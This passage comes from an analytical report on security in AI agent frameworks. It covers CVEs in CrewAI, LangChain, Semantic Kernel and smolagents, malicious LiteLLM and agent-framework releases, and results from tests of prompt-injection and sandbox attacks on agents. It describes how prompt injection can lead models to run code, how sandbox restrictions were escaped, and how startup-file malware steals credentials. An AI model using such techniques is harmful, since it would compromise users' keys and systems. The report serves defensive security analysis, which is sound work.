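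The other two flaws were missing checks. A tool for loading JSON files would read any file on the server (CVE-2026-2285). Several search tools would fetch any web address, including internal ones that an outsider could not reach (CVE-2026-2286). This second flaw, known as server-side request forgery, can expose credentials on a cloud server because cloud providers often make a machine's temporary credentials available at an internal address.

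CrewAI wrote one function to check file paths and another to check web addresses, and applied them in more than 20 tools. Having so many tools probably increased the risk, because a developer could omit the check in any tool that opened files or web addresses.

CERT/CC attributes three of the four flaws to default settings in the main CrewAI agent and its Docker images. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026), which covers the switch away from Docker, also lists crewai as the affected product. But the code interpreter, file loader and search tools are part of crewai-tools, which users install separately.

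### Microsoft's frameworks

Microsoft's security researchers found a serious chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a graphical tool for building AutoGen agents. A malicious website could run programs on a developer's computer if an agent visited it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads*. Microsoft fixed the chain before any affected code reached PyPI, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches AutoGen Studio Bug Chain That Allowed Arbitrary Command Execution*. Only developers who had built the tool from the GitHub repository during a short period were at risk.

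Microsoft Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, also had a flaw in how it loaded checkpoints. Vaughan reports that a prompt injection in one session could run code in another. Microsoft paid the researchers $10,000 but did not assign a CVE number, so a scanner that relies on CVE records would not flag it.

Semantic Kernel, the other library that Agent Framework replaces, had two critical flaws in 2026, neither of which required much code. According to PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)*, one let text from a document database reach `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. The other let the model call a method that saved files on the host machine, which it should not have been able to do.

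### Eight advisories compared

The table leaves out Microsoft's cases because the AutoGen Studio flaws never reached a published package, the Agent Framework flaw has no CVE record, and Semantic Kernel is not one of the four frameworks. It also leaves out two CrewAI flaws that closely resemble the two it includes.

| Advisory | Package | Default install? | What the code does | Input that reaches the flaw | What an attacker could gain |
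|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 | langchain-core | Yes | Rebuilds objects | Extra fields in model replies | Secrets from environment variables |
| CVE-2026-44843 | langchain-core | Yes | Rebuilds objects | Unchecked structured data from users | False chat history, possibly credentials |
| CVE-2025-64439 | langgraph-checkpoint | Yes | Rebuilds agent state | Malicious content in saved state | Running code |
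| CVE-2026-28277 | langgraph | Yes | Rebuilds agent state | Manipulated checkpoints | Running code |
| CVE-2025-67644 | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite | No | Queries a database | Filters in history searches | Control over checkpoints |
| CVE-2025-1793 | Eight LlamaIndex connectors | No | Queries databases | Values used in queries | Reading and changing stored data |
| CVE-2026-2275 | crewai-tools | No | Runs code | Code written by the model | Escape from the restricted mode |
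| CVE-2026-2286 | crewai-tools | No | Fetches web addresses | Addresses supplied to search tools | Internal pages and credentials |

The four integration flaws are in packages that people install so that an agent can query a database, fetch a page or run a program. A cautious developer can leave these packages out. The loaders in the core packages are easier to overlook, because a developer who turns on streaming or saves a conversation may not realise that the framework will then create objects from the saved data.

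All four core flaws are in packages that come with LangChain, while CrewAI's much larger default install contains none of the eight flaws. Choosing the framework with fewer dependencies would not have avoided these flaws. This doesn't show that LangChain is less secure than CrewAI, because LangChain is more popular and so also attracts more researchers.

The even split between core packages and integrations depends on how CVE assigners group flaws. LlamaIndex's eight faulty connectors share one CVE number, while CrewAI's four flaws each have their own. Counting the affected packages in the table instead would give three core packages and ten integrations.

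The table lists no third-party dependencies because maintainers normally publish an advisory under the name of the package that has the flaw. A vulnerability in Pydantic, for example, would appear under Pydantic, even if it affected every LangChain user. A search for the frameworks' own advisories will therefore miss most flaws in their dependencies.

### A few dangerous lines in a large codebase

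The eight cases show why a total line count is a poor measure of risk. A mistake in a loader can expose the agent's credentials, whereas date-formatting code with a bug usually just produces a wrong date. The code's apparent purpose can also be misleading. LangChain's Jinja2 prompt templates can run Python, even though they appear only to format text, so LangChain blocked them in its loader by default.

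Fixing a vulnerability can also increase the line count. Cyata describes the December flaw as "the absence of code" because the saving functions lacked a necessary step, which the fix added. CrewAI also had to add code to check file paths and web addresses. Removing the code interpreter reduced both code and risk, but only because CrewAI gave up the feature.

One argument for counting lines is that dangerous ones are harder to find in a large codebase, and Cyata's account partly supports it. The missing step went unnoticed for two and a half years in a heavily studied framework, and Porat had to search many packages for a class that did something useful to an attacker when created. Cyata also warns that a quick review may not find every route to the flaw and recommends updating instead.

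Porat started with dangerous operations and worked backwards to see how an attacker might reach them. A reviewer can find the calls to a loader or to `eval` with a text search, even in a very large repository. Tracing all the routes by which hostile data can reach those calls takes longer. More code tends to create more routes, which makes a review harder, but thousands of lines that never touch the loader add little difficulty.

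### How the choice of cases affects the result

Porat contributed to six of the eight findings, first at Cyata and later at Check Point. In the December case, Porat examined deserialization because it was an obvious target, so the large number of deserialization flaws in the table partly reflects where one researcher looked. Porat had also noticed that earlier work on LangChain concentrated on its tools and integrations and had found very little in the core. In 2023, the best-known LangChain flaws were in chains (ready-made sequences of steps) that ran Python code written by the model, so code execution flaws would have made up a much larger share of a similar table from that year.

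*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) classified 5,669 bug reports from the agent frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. The bugs were concentrated in interfaces, configuration, parsing and serialization (turning objects into data). Most were ordinary malfunctions, and the study excluded security advisories that only described a theoretical problem. It provides some independent evidence that developers often make mistakes in code that converts data, but it doesn't show how often those mistakes are exploitable.

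Eight hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate the number of flaws per thousand lines or the share of all flaws that are in core code. They also exclude mistakes in applications built with the frameworks. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application in CrewAI and AutoGen and ran the same attacks on both versions. Most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and had little to do with the choice of framework.

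## What happens when a dependency's release is malicious?

A malicious release is a version of a legitimate package that an attacker has altered and published under its real name. Victims install and run the malicious code themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to find a way to reach it, as they would with an accidental flaw. In 2026, two such attacks hit LiteLLM, a library that agent developers use to call many model providers, and one hit Microsoft Agent Framework.

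### LiteLLM in March

The March attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. LiteLLM ran it in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages each version. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and the tampered scanner copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

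On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both versions collected login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where the shop's agent keeps its OpenAI key. In a Kubernetes cluster, the malware also tried to read all the cluster's secrets and start a privileged container on every machine, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

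In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the module for LiteLLM's proxy server, a gateway through which a company can route all its model requests, and it ran only when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the malicious code whenever Python started.

FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, discovered the attack because of a bug in the malware. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed version 1.82.8 as a transitive dependency. The startup file launched a second Python process, which ran the startup file again and launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. Without this bug, the attack would probably have lasted longer.

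Accounts differ on how long the LiteLLM attack lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The download rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 a minute for FutureSearch and 800 for PyPI, so these two accounts differ mainly on when the attack ended. PyPI runs the registry and removed the files, so its figures are probably more accurate. Downloads include automated builds, so neither total is the number of victims.

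The malicious LiteLLM releases added at most about 125 organisations to the stolen data, far fewer than the often-repeated figure of 2,500. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) attributes the possible exposure of these organisations to the releases, but SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of them were already in the data before the attackers published the releases. Most of the exposure therefore came from earlier stages of the campaign.

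### Which version ranges admitted the March releases

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that named LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) accepted at least one of the malicious versions. Most of them set a minimum version and no maximum. The other 283 excluded both versions, 209 with an exact pin and 74 with an upper limit.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack fetched the newest version. This is much lower than 88%, partly because many applications use a lock file, which fixes the version even when the package's own requirements allow newer ones. Some projects also limited the version too late to help. Sourcegraph's *detecting supply chain attacks at scale with deep search* lists a repository that accepted only versions below 1.82.7, a limit that someone almost certainly chose after learning which version was malicious.

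Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists nine projects that depended directly on LiteLLM, including CrewAI and the agent frameworks Agno and Camel-AI. This is only partly right for CrewAI, because Moura had already made LiteLLM an optional extra. The extra's version range allowed both malicious releases.

CrewAI's earlier requirement, `litellm==1.74.9`, would have kept out both malicious releases. That older version of CrewAI installed LiteLLM for every user, but on 24 March it was safer than the newer version with the extra. Comparing the two by number of dependencies would have made the older version look less safe.

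Users could also install LiteLLM without choosing it. In autumn 2025, for example, the crewai-tools collection brought it in through a browser library. LangChain was less exposed because the 15 packages on its default lists do not include LiteLLM. The LlamaIndex starter bundle did not require it directly either. If users had added LiteLLM to either framework, their exposure depended on the version range that they or their integration package had set.

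CrewAI responded in the release after version 1.12.0 by limiting LiteLLM to version 1.82.6, the last one before the attack, and publishing a guide to using CrewAI without LiteLLM. The release also added direct connections to six more model services, which gave users fewer reasons to install LiteLLM.

### LiteLLM again in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new pipeline and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces a stored publishing token with short-lived tokens issued to a project's pipeline. FutureSearch had argued that this feature would have prevented the attack. In October, the attacker bypassed it by taking control of the pipeline.

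*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which LiteLLM ran agents. Staff quickly removed the file but did not revoke the key, and on 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation so that its agents could propose code changes.

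The attacker now had access to every repository and soon also stole tokens from two engineers. The attacker then targeted the repository that controls releases, first proposing a change in the usual way. When that didn't get approval, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.

LiteLLM normally required approval for a release from an account tied to a physical device in its office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier in the week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker used a different stolen token for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

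LiteLLM's pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Staff noticed shortly before 13:00, froze the release on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. Pinned dependencies had protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March, but this time the images themselves were malicious. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four affected labels, including `latest` and `main-stable`. Such a label works like an unpinned requirement, because the publisher can point it at a new image at any time.

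Version 1.107.0 contained two files that run whenever Python starts. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) identifies one as a credential stealer and the other as a backdoor, which lets the attacker return later. Besides the kinds of credentials taken in March, the malware collected browser passwords and the keys for model providers stored in the proxy server's database. A company that routes all its requests through LiteLLM may keep its keys for every provider in that database, which helps explain why attackers chose the project twice.

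### Microsoft's agent-framework in November

On 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, the main package of Microsoft Agent Framework. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both were gone from PyPI by about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis by the security company Wiz.

The malware mainly targeted Microsoft's cloud, Azure. It collected credential files, requested access tokens for 12 kinds of Azure service, and searched the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes. The second version could also steal tokens from GitHub's build service. It used different file names, so a search for only the first version's files would have missed it.

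On the day of the attack, investigators had not confirmed how the attacker got in. Read found no matching release or malicious code in Microsoft's GitHub repository. Version 1.26.1 also lacked the source archive and new version of agent-framework-core that Microsoft normally publishes with each release. The attacker therefore probably uploaded it directly to PyPI, as in the March attack on LiteLLM.

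The attack's reach was small. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, so the two versions may have had around 220 downloads in 55 minutes. The malware sent its data to a free public service that captured at most 50 transmissions, and several of those may have come from one machine because the malware could run each time Python started. But even one transmission could contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

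| Release | Time on PyPI | Route of entry | What started the malware | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, 24 March | 2 h 32 min | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | Import of the proxy module; also a startup file in 1.82.8 | Over 119,000 downloads |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, 21 October | 1 h 43 min | Stolen GitHub tokens and LiteLLM's own pipeline | Startup files | PyPI and four container labels |
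| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, 17 November | About 55 min | Unconfirmed on the day | Startup file in 1.26.2; startup file and import in 1.26.1 | At most 50 transmissions |

### Why a startup file matters

Each time Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in the folder of installed packages. These files normally list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, before the application's own code runs. The `.pth` file in agent-framework 1.26.1 had one line, which loaded the malware.

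FutureSearch reports that installing LiteLLM 1.82.8 was enough to expose a developer to the malware. Suppose the shop's developer has that version installed but calls OpenAI's models through LangChain, so the agent never imports LiteLLM. The next time the agent restarts, Python runs the startup file and the malware takes the OpenAI key. Any other program that uses the same Python installation, such as a test or a code formatter, would also trigger the malware.

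Reachability analysis would not have given a warning, because the application never calls LiteLLM. The analysis would have been more useful for version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only in programs that imported the proxy server. But reachability tools look for known flaws in code written in good faith, and nobody had yet reported this code as malicious.

A line count would have been no better, because a one-line startup file and a small module hardly change the size of a package. The malware also needs no new dependencies. The relevant list for this threat is the list of installed packages, because every installed package belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), whether or not the agent uses it.

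### The chance of at least one compromise

A simple model of malicious releases uses the same arithmetic as the one for vulnerability reports. If each of n packages independently has a chance p of a malicious release within a year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the chance p that a package has a malicious release in a year is 0.1%, the chance of at least one such release is about 3% with 30 packages and about 13% with 144, the number of names in the dependency tree of crewai 0.201.1. While p is small, the risk for n packages is close to n times p, so doubling the number of packages nearly doubles the risk. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and each of the model's assumptions is doubtful.

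Packages differ greatly in p. An attacker gains more by compromising a popular package that handles credentials than one that compares version numbers. If p were 15% for one of the 30 packages and 0.1% for each of the other 29, the combined chance would be about 17%, which is higher than for the 144 ordinary packages. Removing the one attractive target would help far more than removing a dozen obscure ones. The two attacks on LiteLLM in seven months suggest that its p was well above 0.1%.

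Some packages also share a publisher. Seven of the 15 packages on LangChain's default lists come from the company LangChain. If one stolen account could alter all seven, there would be nine separate targets instead of 15, and the model's result would fall from 1.5% to 0.9%. PyPI can restrict a token to a single project, so the right figure for a given theft may lie between the two.

Compromises can spread from one publisher to another. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use credentials stolen from one project's developers to alter the next project. Three days after the malicious LiteLLM releases, the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service. LiteLLM (2026) describes a coordinated attack in May that produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the client for Mistral, a model provider.

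If p stays the same, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one compromise. In the extreme case, where either all 144 packages were compromised or none were, the chance would be 0.1% instead of the simple model's 13%. But an affected user would have to deal with many malicious packages at once.

The model also leaves out whether the user installs anything while the malicious release is available. A team that installs the newest versions once a week, at a random time, has about a 1.5% chance of installing during a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes, which reduces the 13% to about 0.2%. A build system that installs the newest versions every hour would almost always install during the window. This difference in install frequency affects the risk much more than the difference between 30 packages and 144.

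### Would a shorter dependency list have helped?

These incidents can be read as support for counting dependencies, since each dependency adds code whose publisher could lose a token, leave an exposed key in use, or run a compromised tool. The March release reached FutureSearch through a plugin's transitive dependencies, and LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks could bring the package in the same way. CrewAI had removed LiteLLM from its default install, which protected users who had installed neither the LiteLLM extra nor anything else that required the package.

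The November attack, however, would have delivered the stealer even if agent-framework had required no other packages, because the attacker altered the framework's own package. Defenders can't eliminate this risk by removing dependencies, since they need that package to use the framework.

Developers who had installed only agent-framework-core did not receive the malicious code, because the attacker altered only the main package. Their smaller installation protected them mostly by luck. If the attacker had altered the core instead, the malicious release would also have reached everyone who installed the main package with a version range that allowed it.

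The count is therefore somewhat useful as a measure of trust, since each extra publisher is another that can fail. It is much less useful for predicting where an attack will come from. It gives LiteLLM the same weight as a library that computes fingerprints, and it omits Trivy, which ran only in LiteLLM's pipeline and so was on no user's dependency list. Every publisher relies on similar tools and accounts, which a package's users have no practical way to count.

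### Pins, hashes and delayed updates

All three attacks used new version numbers, so an exact pin to an earlier version kept the malicious code out. A lock file also pins transitive dependencies, but it protects only the application that uses it. If a library's published requirements are loose, people who install it can still get the newest version of its dependencies.

PyPI recommends that lock files also contain hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and the installer rejects a file whose fingerprint does not match the one in the lock file. The command `pip freeze`, which many developers use to record their packages, saves only names and versions.

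Hashes matter because one version of a package can include several files, such as ones for different operating systems. An attacker with a publisher's credentials used to be able to add a malicious file to an old release, and an installer that checked only the version might have installed it. In July 2026, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Larson's announcement, quoted in Willison (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

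A hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. A developer who created a lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March could have recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.82.8, and the malware would then have passed the hash check in every later installation from that file. Signatures have a similar limit. LiteLLM's pipeline signed the October release, so the signature correctly identified the pipeline that built it, but an attacker controlled that pipeline.

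Another defence is to wait before installing a new release. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. The installer uv supports it through a setting, and PyPI announced in April that pip would soon do the same. Even a one-day delay would have kept out all the malicious PyPI releases in the table, because none of them stayed available for three hours. The setting does not cover container images, which users have to pin separately.

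Waiting works only if someone finds the malware before the delay ends. If everybody waited three days, fewer users would run a new release early and notice a crash, as FutureSearch did. Security companies can partly make up for this by scanning new releases. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected both November versions within three minutes of publication, but a better-hidden attack could go undetected for longer than the delay.

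Pins and delays also hold back security fixes. CrewAI's limit of 1.82.6 kept out LiteLLM 1.83.0, the first clean release after the attack, and would have kept out every later fix until CrewAI raised the limit. The exact pin to 1.74.9 kept out newer releases for longer.

PyPI therefore advises developers to combine a delay with a vulnerability scanner and to make exceptions for urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose dependency updates automatically, skip the delay for security updates by default. Three days is a long time to wait for a fix to a flaw like the one in langchain-core's loader, which could expose an agent's keys. The delay may do little harm for routine fixes, since many maintainers take longer than that to update anyway.

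## Are very small agent frameworks safer?

Very small frameworks are easier to check than large ones, but small size does little to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The damage depends mostly on whether the agent runs in isolation, for example in a container, and on which files and credentials it can reach.

People who favour small frameworks often make three claims together: that someone can read all the code, that the code has fewer flaws, and that a compromise does less harm. Smolagents and NanoClaw, two projects that advertise their small size, help separate these claims. Smolagents is a Python library from the AI company Hugging Face, and NanoClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers.

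### What the 1,000 lines of smolagents cover

In the standard smolagents agent, the model acts by writing a short Python program that calls the available tools as functions, and the library runs it. According to PyPI's *smolagents* page, "the logic for agents fits in ~1,000 lines of code", all in a single file, agents.py.

Hugging Face's *Agents* reference for version 1.26.0 links to a function that starts on line 1,779 of agents.py, so the file is longer than 1,000 lines. The figure of 1,000 could still be right for source lines, but only if at least 44% of the file is blank lines, comments or docstrings.

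The package also contains other files. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* links to line 1,688 of the file that runs model-written code locally and to line 1,067 of the file that sends it to a sandbox. Similar links show that the files for the model connections, the web interface and the agent's memory have at least 860, 422 and 273 lines. Together, the six files have at least 6,089 physical lines, about six times the advertised figure. At 161.5 kB, the smolagents wheel is nearly as large as LangChain's main wheel, although LangChain keeps much of its code in other packages.

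*smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) lists six direct dependencies for the default install: huggingface-hub, requests, rich, jinja2, Pillow and python-dotenv. That is twice as many as langchain and a fifth of crewai's 30. Pillow also bundles 16 libraries. DepScope's *smolagents* entry gives 53 dependencies because it includes extras. DepScope gives the same total for crewai, so its totals don't show the large difference between the default installs.

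### Six flaws outside agents.py

Running model-written code is probably the riskiest thing smolagents does. By default, its local executor runs this code in the agent's own process. The executor evaluates the program's operations itself, allows only approved imports and restricts Python's built-in functions.

These restrictions have failed several times. NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* confirms that in smolagents 1.14.0 an attacker could use approved modules and functions to escape the restrictions and run any code on the host. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0, which piwheels' *smolagents* page dates to 27 May 2025, two months before NIST published its record.

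OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes another escape, in which the attacker uses prompt injection to get the model to write the malicious program. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) reports that the fix was incomplete. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* lists three more flaws: the local executor could send requests to internal web addresses, the remote executor loaded data unsafely, and a web browsing tool was vulnerable to injection.

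None of the six flaws is in agents.py, so a reviewer who read only the advertised 1,000 lines would have missed them all. Four are in the local executor. Researchers may have concentrated on it because it is an obvious target, but attackers have the same reason to start there.

Snyk lists no fixed version for the unsafe loading or the internal requests. Its entry on unsafe loading may be out of date, because in version 1.26.0 the remote executor rejects the dangerous data format unless the developer allows it.

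Hugging Face warns developers not to use the local executor as a security boundary and recommends Docker or one of three cloud sandboxes (E2B, Blaxel and Modal). According to Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, the only secure way to run model-written code is to isolate it from the local environment. Yet the local executor remains the default, so developers who copy the quick demo from the PyPI page get it despite the warning on the same page.

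Small size doesn't protect a framework against a malicious release either. The PyPI page shows that the uploader of smolagents 1.26.0 did not use PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, which relies on short-lived tokens. If the uploader used a stored token instead, someone who stole it could publish a malicious version of smolagents, as attackers did with LiteLLM in March.

### NanoClaw's growth from 500 to 29,300 lines

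According to VentureBeat (2026), the software engineer Gavriel Cohen released NanoClaw on 31 January 2026 because he found OpenClaw too large to review. OpenClaw is an assistant that can use its owner's files, messages and command line. NanoClaw and OpenClaw are both finished applications that include code for messaging and scheduling, so their sizes are not directly comparable with those of libraries such as LangChain.

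In October 2026, NanoClaw's website listed about 29,300 lines of TypeScript in 200 files for NanoClaw, compared with 434,453 lines in 3,680 files for OpenClaw. It also listed 12 direct dependencies for NanoClaw and 70 for OpenClaw. By these figures, OpenClaw has about 15 times as much code and nearly six times as many direct dependencies.

The OpenClaw figures are probably old. ToolBrain's *NanoClaw Review* (2026), written when NanoClaw had about 3,900 lines, already lists OpenClaw at 3,680 files and about 434,000 lines. NanoClaw's developers seem to have updated their own project's count but not OpenClaw's, so the current ratio could be quite different from 15.

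Early reports of NanoClaw's size also varied. VentureBeat reported roughly 500 lines of "core logic". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had skimmed the code, put the "core engine" at about 4,000 lines, as quoted in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 21 February 2026).

| Date | Lines | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 500 | Core logic | VentureBeat |
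| February 2026 | About 4,000 | Core engine | Willison |
| Early 2026 | About 3,900 | About 15 source files | ToolBrain |
| October 2026 | About 29,300 | 200 TypeScript files | NanoClaw |

The figure of 500 lines never covered the whole program. VirtusLab (2026), a software company that analyzed the code in February, repeated the figure but also measured the whole codebase at about 35,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Spread over 500 lines, that would average 70 tokens per line, far too many for ordinary code, while 3,900 lines would give a plausible average of nine.

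On the best available comparison, NanoClaw grew about seven and a half times within the year, from 3,900 to 29,300 lines, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of file. The figure of almost sixtyfold is wrong because it compares NanoClaw's early core with its whole later codebase. VirtusLab's statement that NanoClaw had "1/800th of the code" of OpenClaw similarly compares NanoClaw's core with the whole of OpenClaw. Using 3,900 lines, the fraction would have been about 1/110.

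### What NanoClaw's count leaves out

The biggest omission from NanoClaw's advertised code size is the agent framework itself. NanoClaw's own code receives messages, starts containers and delivers replies. Inside each container, the Claude Agent SDK, a library from Anthropic, runs the loop in which the model chooses actions. The 1,000 lines of smolagents mainly cover this loop, so the two projects' advertised figures describe mostly different parts of an agent.

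NanoClaw also needs Node.js to run its main program, Bun to run JavaScript inside its containers, Docker to create those containers, and an operating system. A separate program, OneCLI's Agent Vault, stores the user's API keys. NanoClaw's line count includes none of these, although the user's security depends on several of them.

Which components belong to the trusted computing base (TCB) depends on what the user wants to protect. Docker and the operating system kernel keep the agent away from the rest of the computer, so both are in the TCB for the user's private files. The Claude Agent SDK runs inside the container, so it is not in the TCB for those files. But a malicious release of the SDK could read or change any folders the user has shared with the agent, so the SDK is in the TCB for those folders. The vault is in the TCB for the API keys.

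The Linux kernel alone, in the version that Shin and colleagues studied, had more than three million lines, about a hundred times as many as NanoClaw has now. Users trust the kernel without reading it first, because a great many people have used, attacked and repaired it.

Users also change NanoClaw's code. To add a messaging service, they run a "skill", a set of instructions that a coding assistant follows to modify their copy. This keeps unused connectors out of each copy, but Fumics' *500 Lines vs. 50 Modules* (2026) points out that merging later changes from the original project becomes painful. A review of the official code does not cover a user's altered copy, and security fixes may take longer to reach it.

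### What follows from size and what follows from the container

Only the claim that small frameworks are easier to read follows directly from their size, and NanoClaw's growth has weakened it. VentureBeat reported that a person or an AI could audit the 500-line core in about eight minutes. At that speed, 29,300 lines would take nearly eight hours. NanoClaw's website now gives "an afternoon" as the time needed to understand the code, still much less than the one to two weeks it gives for OpenClaw. Finding subtle security flaws would take longer in either case.

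Less code usually means fewer flaws in total, but the relationship was weak in Windows Vista, and new code can have more flaws per line than the mature code it replaces. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 CVEs in OpenClaw's first five months, including five critical ones. But OpenClaw also had about 366,000 stars on GitHub by May, so it attracted far more scrutiny than most small projects.

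Isolation reduces the harm from a compromise. Software Engineering Daily's *SED1943 NanoClaw* (2026) attributes NanoClaw's protection to a separate container for each agent, credentials kept outside it, and human approval for sensitive actions. Anthropic similarly advises users of its SDK to share only the folders the agent needs, restrict its network access, and have a proxy add credentials to its requests. These measures would work equally well around a large program.

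NanoClaw's early version was much easier to read than the later, larger one, but it protected keys less well. According to an early security note, quoted in Mintlify's documentation for a modified copy, the agent could find its model credentials inside the container. By October, the vault was adding credentials to requests outside the container by default, so the agent never held the keys.

The container has limits too. According to NanoClaw's security documentation, the folders a user shares determine which files the agent can reach, and the program rejects additional folders unless the user has listed them. A setting that blocks direct internet access is off by default because it breaks some tools. With it off, an agent misled by a prompt injection could still send a shared document to an attacker.

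NanoClaw's *Don't trust AI agents* overstates the protection containers provide when it says that an agent cannot escape its container "regardless of configuration". Docker containers on the same Linux machine share its kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let an agent out. If a user shares a sensitive folder with the container, the agent can access it without escaping.

### When moving code out of the core helps

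Pirch and colleagues compare agents to operating systems. The model is like an untrusted user, the tools are like the operations a system offers its users, and the framework is like the kernel that decides which operations to allow. Some operating system designers made the kernel very small, a design called a microkernel, by moving everything else into parts with fewer privileges. This left less privileged code to audit and protect.

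Pirch and colleagues give nanobot as an example of an agent with a small core. Its developers kept little more than the model loop in the core and put most other functions into tools, which use the same interface as third-party tools. HKUDS advertises about 4,000 lines of core code (*nanobot*, 2026), while Pirch and colleagues put the core loop at under 6,000.

The team argues that moving functions out of the core relocates complexity without improving security unless the moved parts have fewer privileges and something checks their interactions with the core.

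In the shop, moving the inventory tool into a separate package would shorten the core, but the tool would still run in the agent's process. Running it as a separate server under its own account would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the core would have to check what the server sends back. Otherwise, the tool could use its output to rewrite the agent's instructions or trigger other tools, and so regain much of the power it had lost.

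Pirch and colleagues tested four agents with up to 16 attacks. Some attacks came as messages from another user and others in malicious skills. The team ran each agent in a virtual machine, restored it to a clean state before every attack, and used a monitor in the operating system to detect effects such as a forbidden file change. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

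| Agent | Design | Successful attacks | Successful attacks on the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a container | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Small core, sandbox switched on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Security-focused rewrite | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |

NemoClaw is the most informative case for separating the effect of code size from that of isolation. It runs OpenClaw's code unchanged inside a container with extra controls. This adds code, yet five fewer attacks succeeded than with OpenClaw alone, and four of those five were attacks on the sandbox.

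Nanobot's result is harder to interpret because the team tested it with its sandbox on. The sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, but the project recommends turning it on. All five attacks on the sandbox failed. Of the other attacks, seven of ten succeeded against Nanobot and all 11 succeeded against OpenClaw. Nanobot's smaller set of features may explain some of this difference, but the sandbox may also have blocked some of these attacks. Separating the two effects would require testing Nanobot with the sandbox off.

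The choice of model also had a large effect. The main tests used the open-weight model Qwen3.5. When the team repeated the 16 OpenClaw attacks with GPT-5.5, only five succeeded. That drop was larger than any difference between agents in the table. However, the team did not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Nanobot's failures support the argument that shrinking an agent's core moves complexity elsewhere. A malicious skill could overwrite the agent's memory, and one skill could read another's private file. Nanobot's developers made the core small but left the parts outside it with too many privileges. In all four agents, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text.

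NanoClaw comes closer to meeting the two conditions because the SDK and the tools run in a container without raw keys, and the vault applies rules to each agent's requests. Smolagents meets them only if the developer chooses a sandbox. With the local executor, the code that runs the model's programs is outside agents.py but has the same access as the rest of the process.

### Checking code that nobody can read

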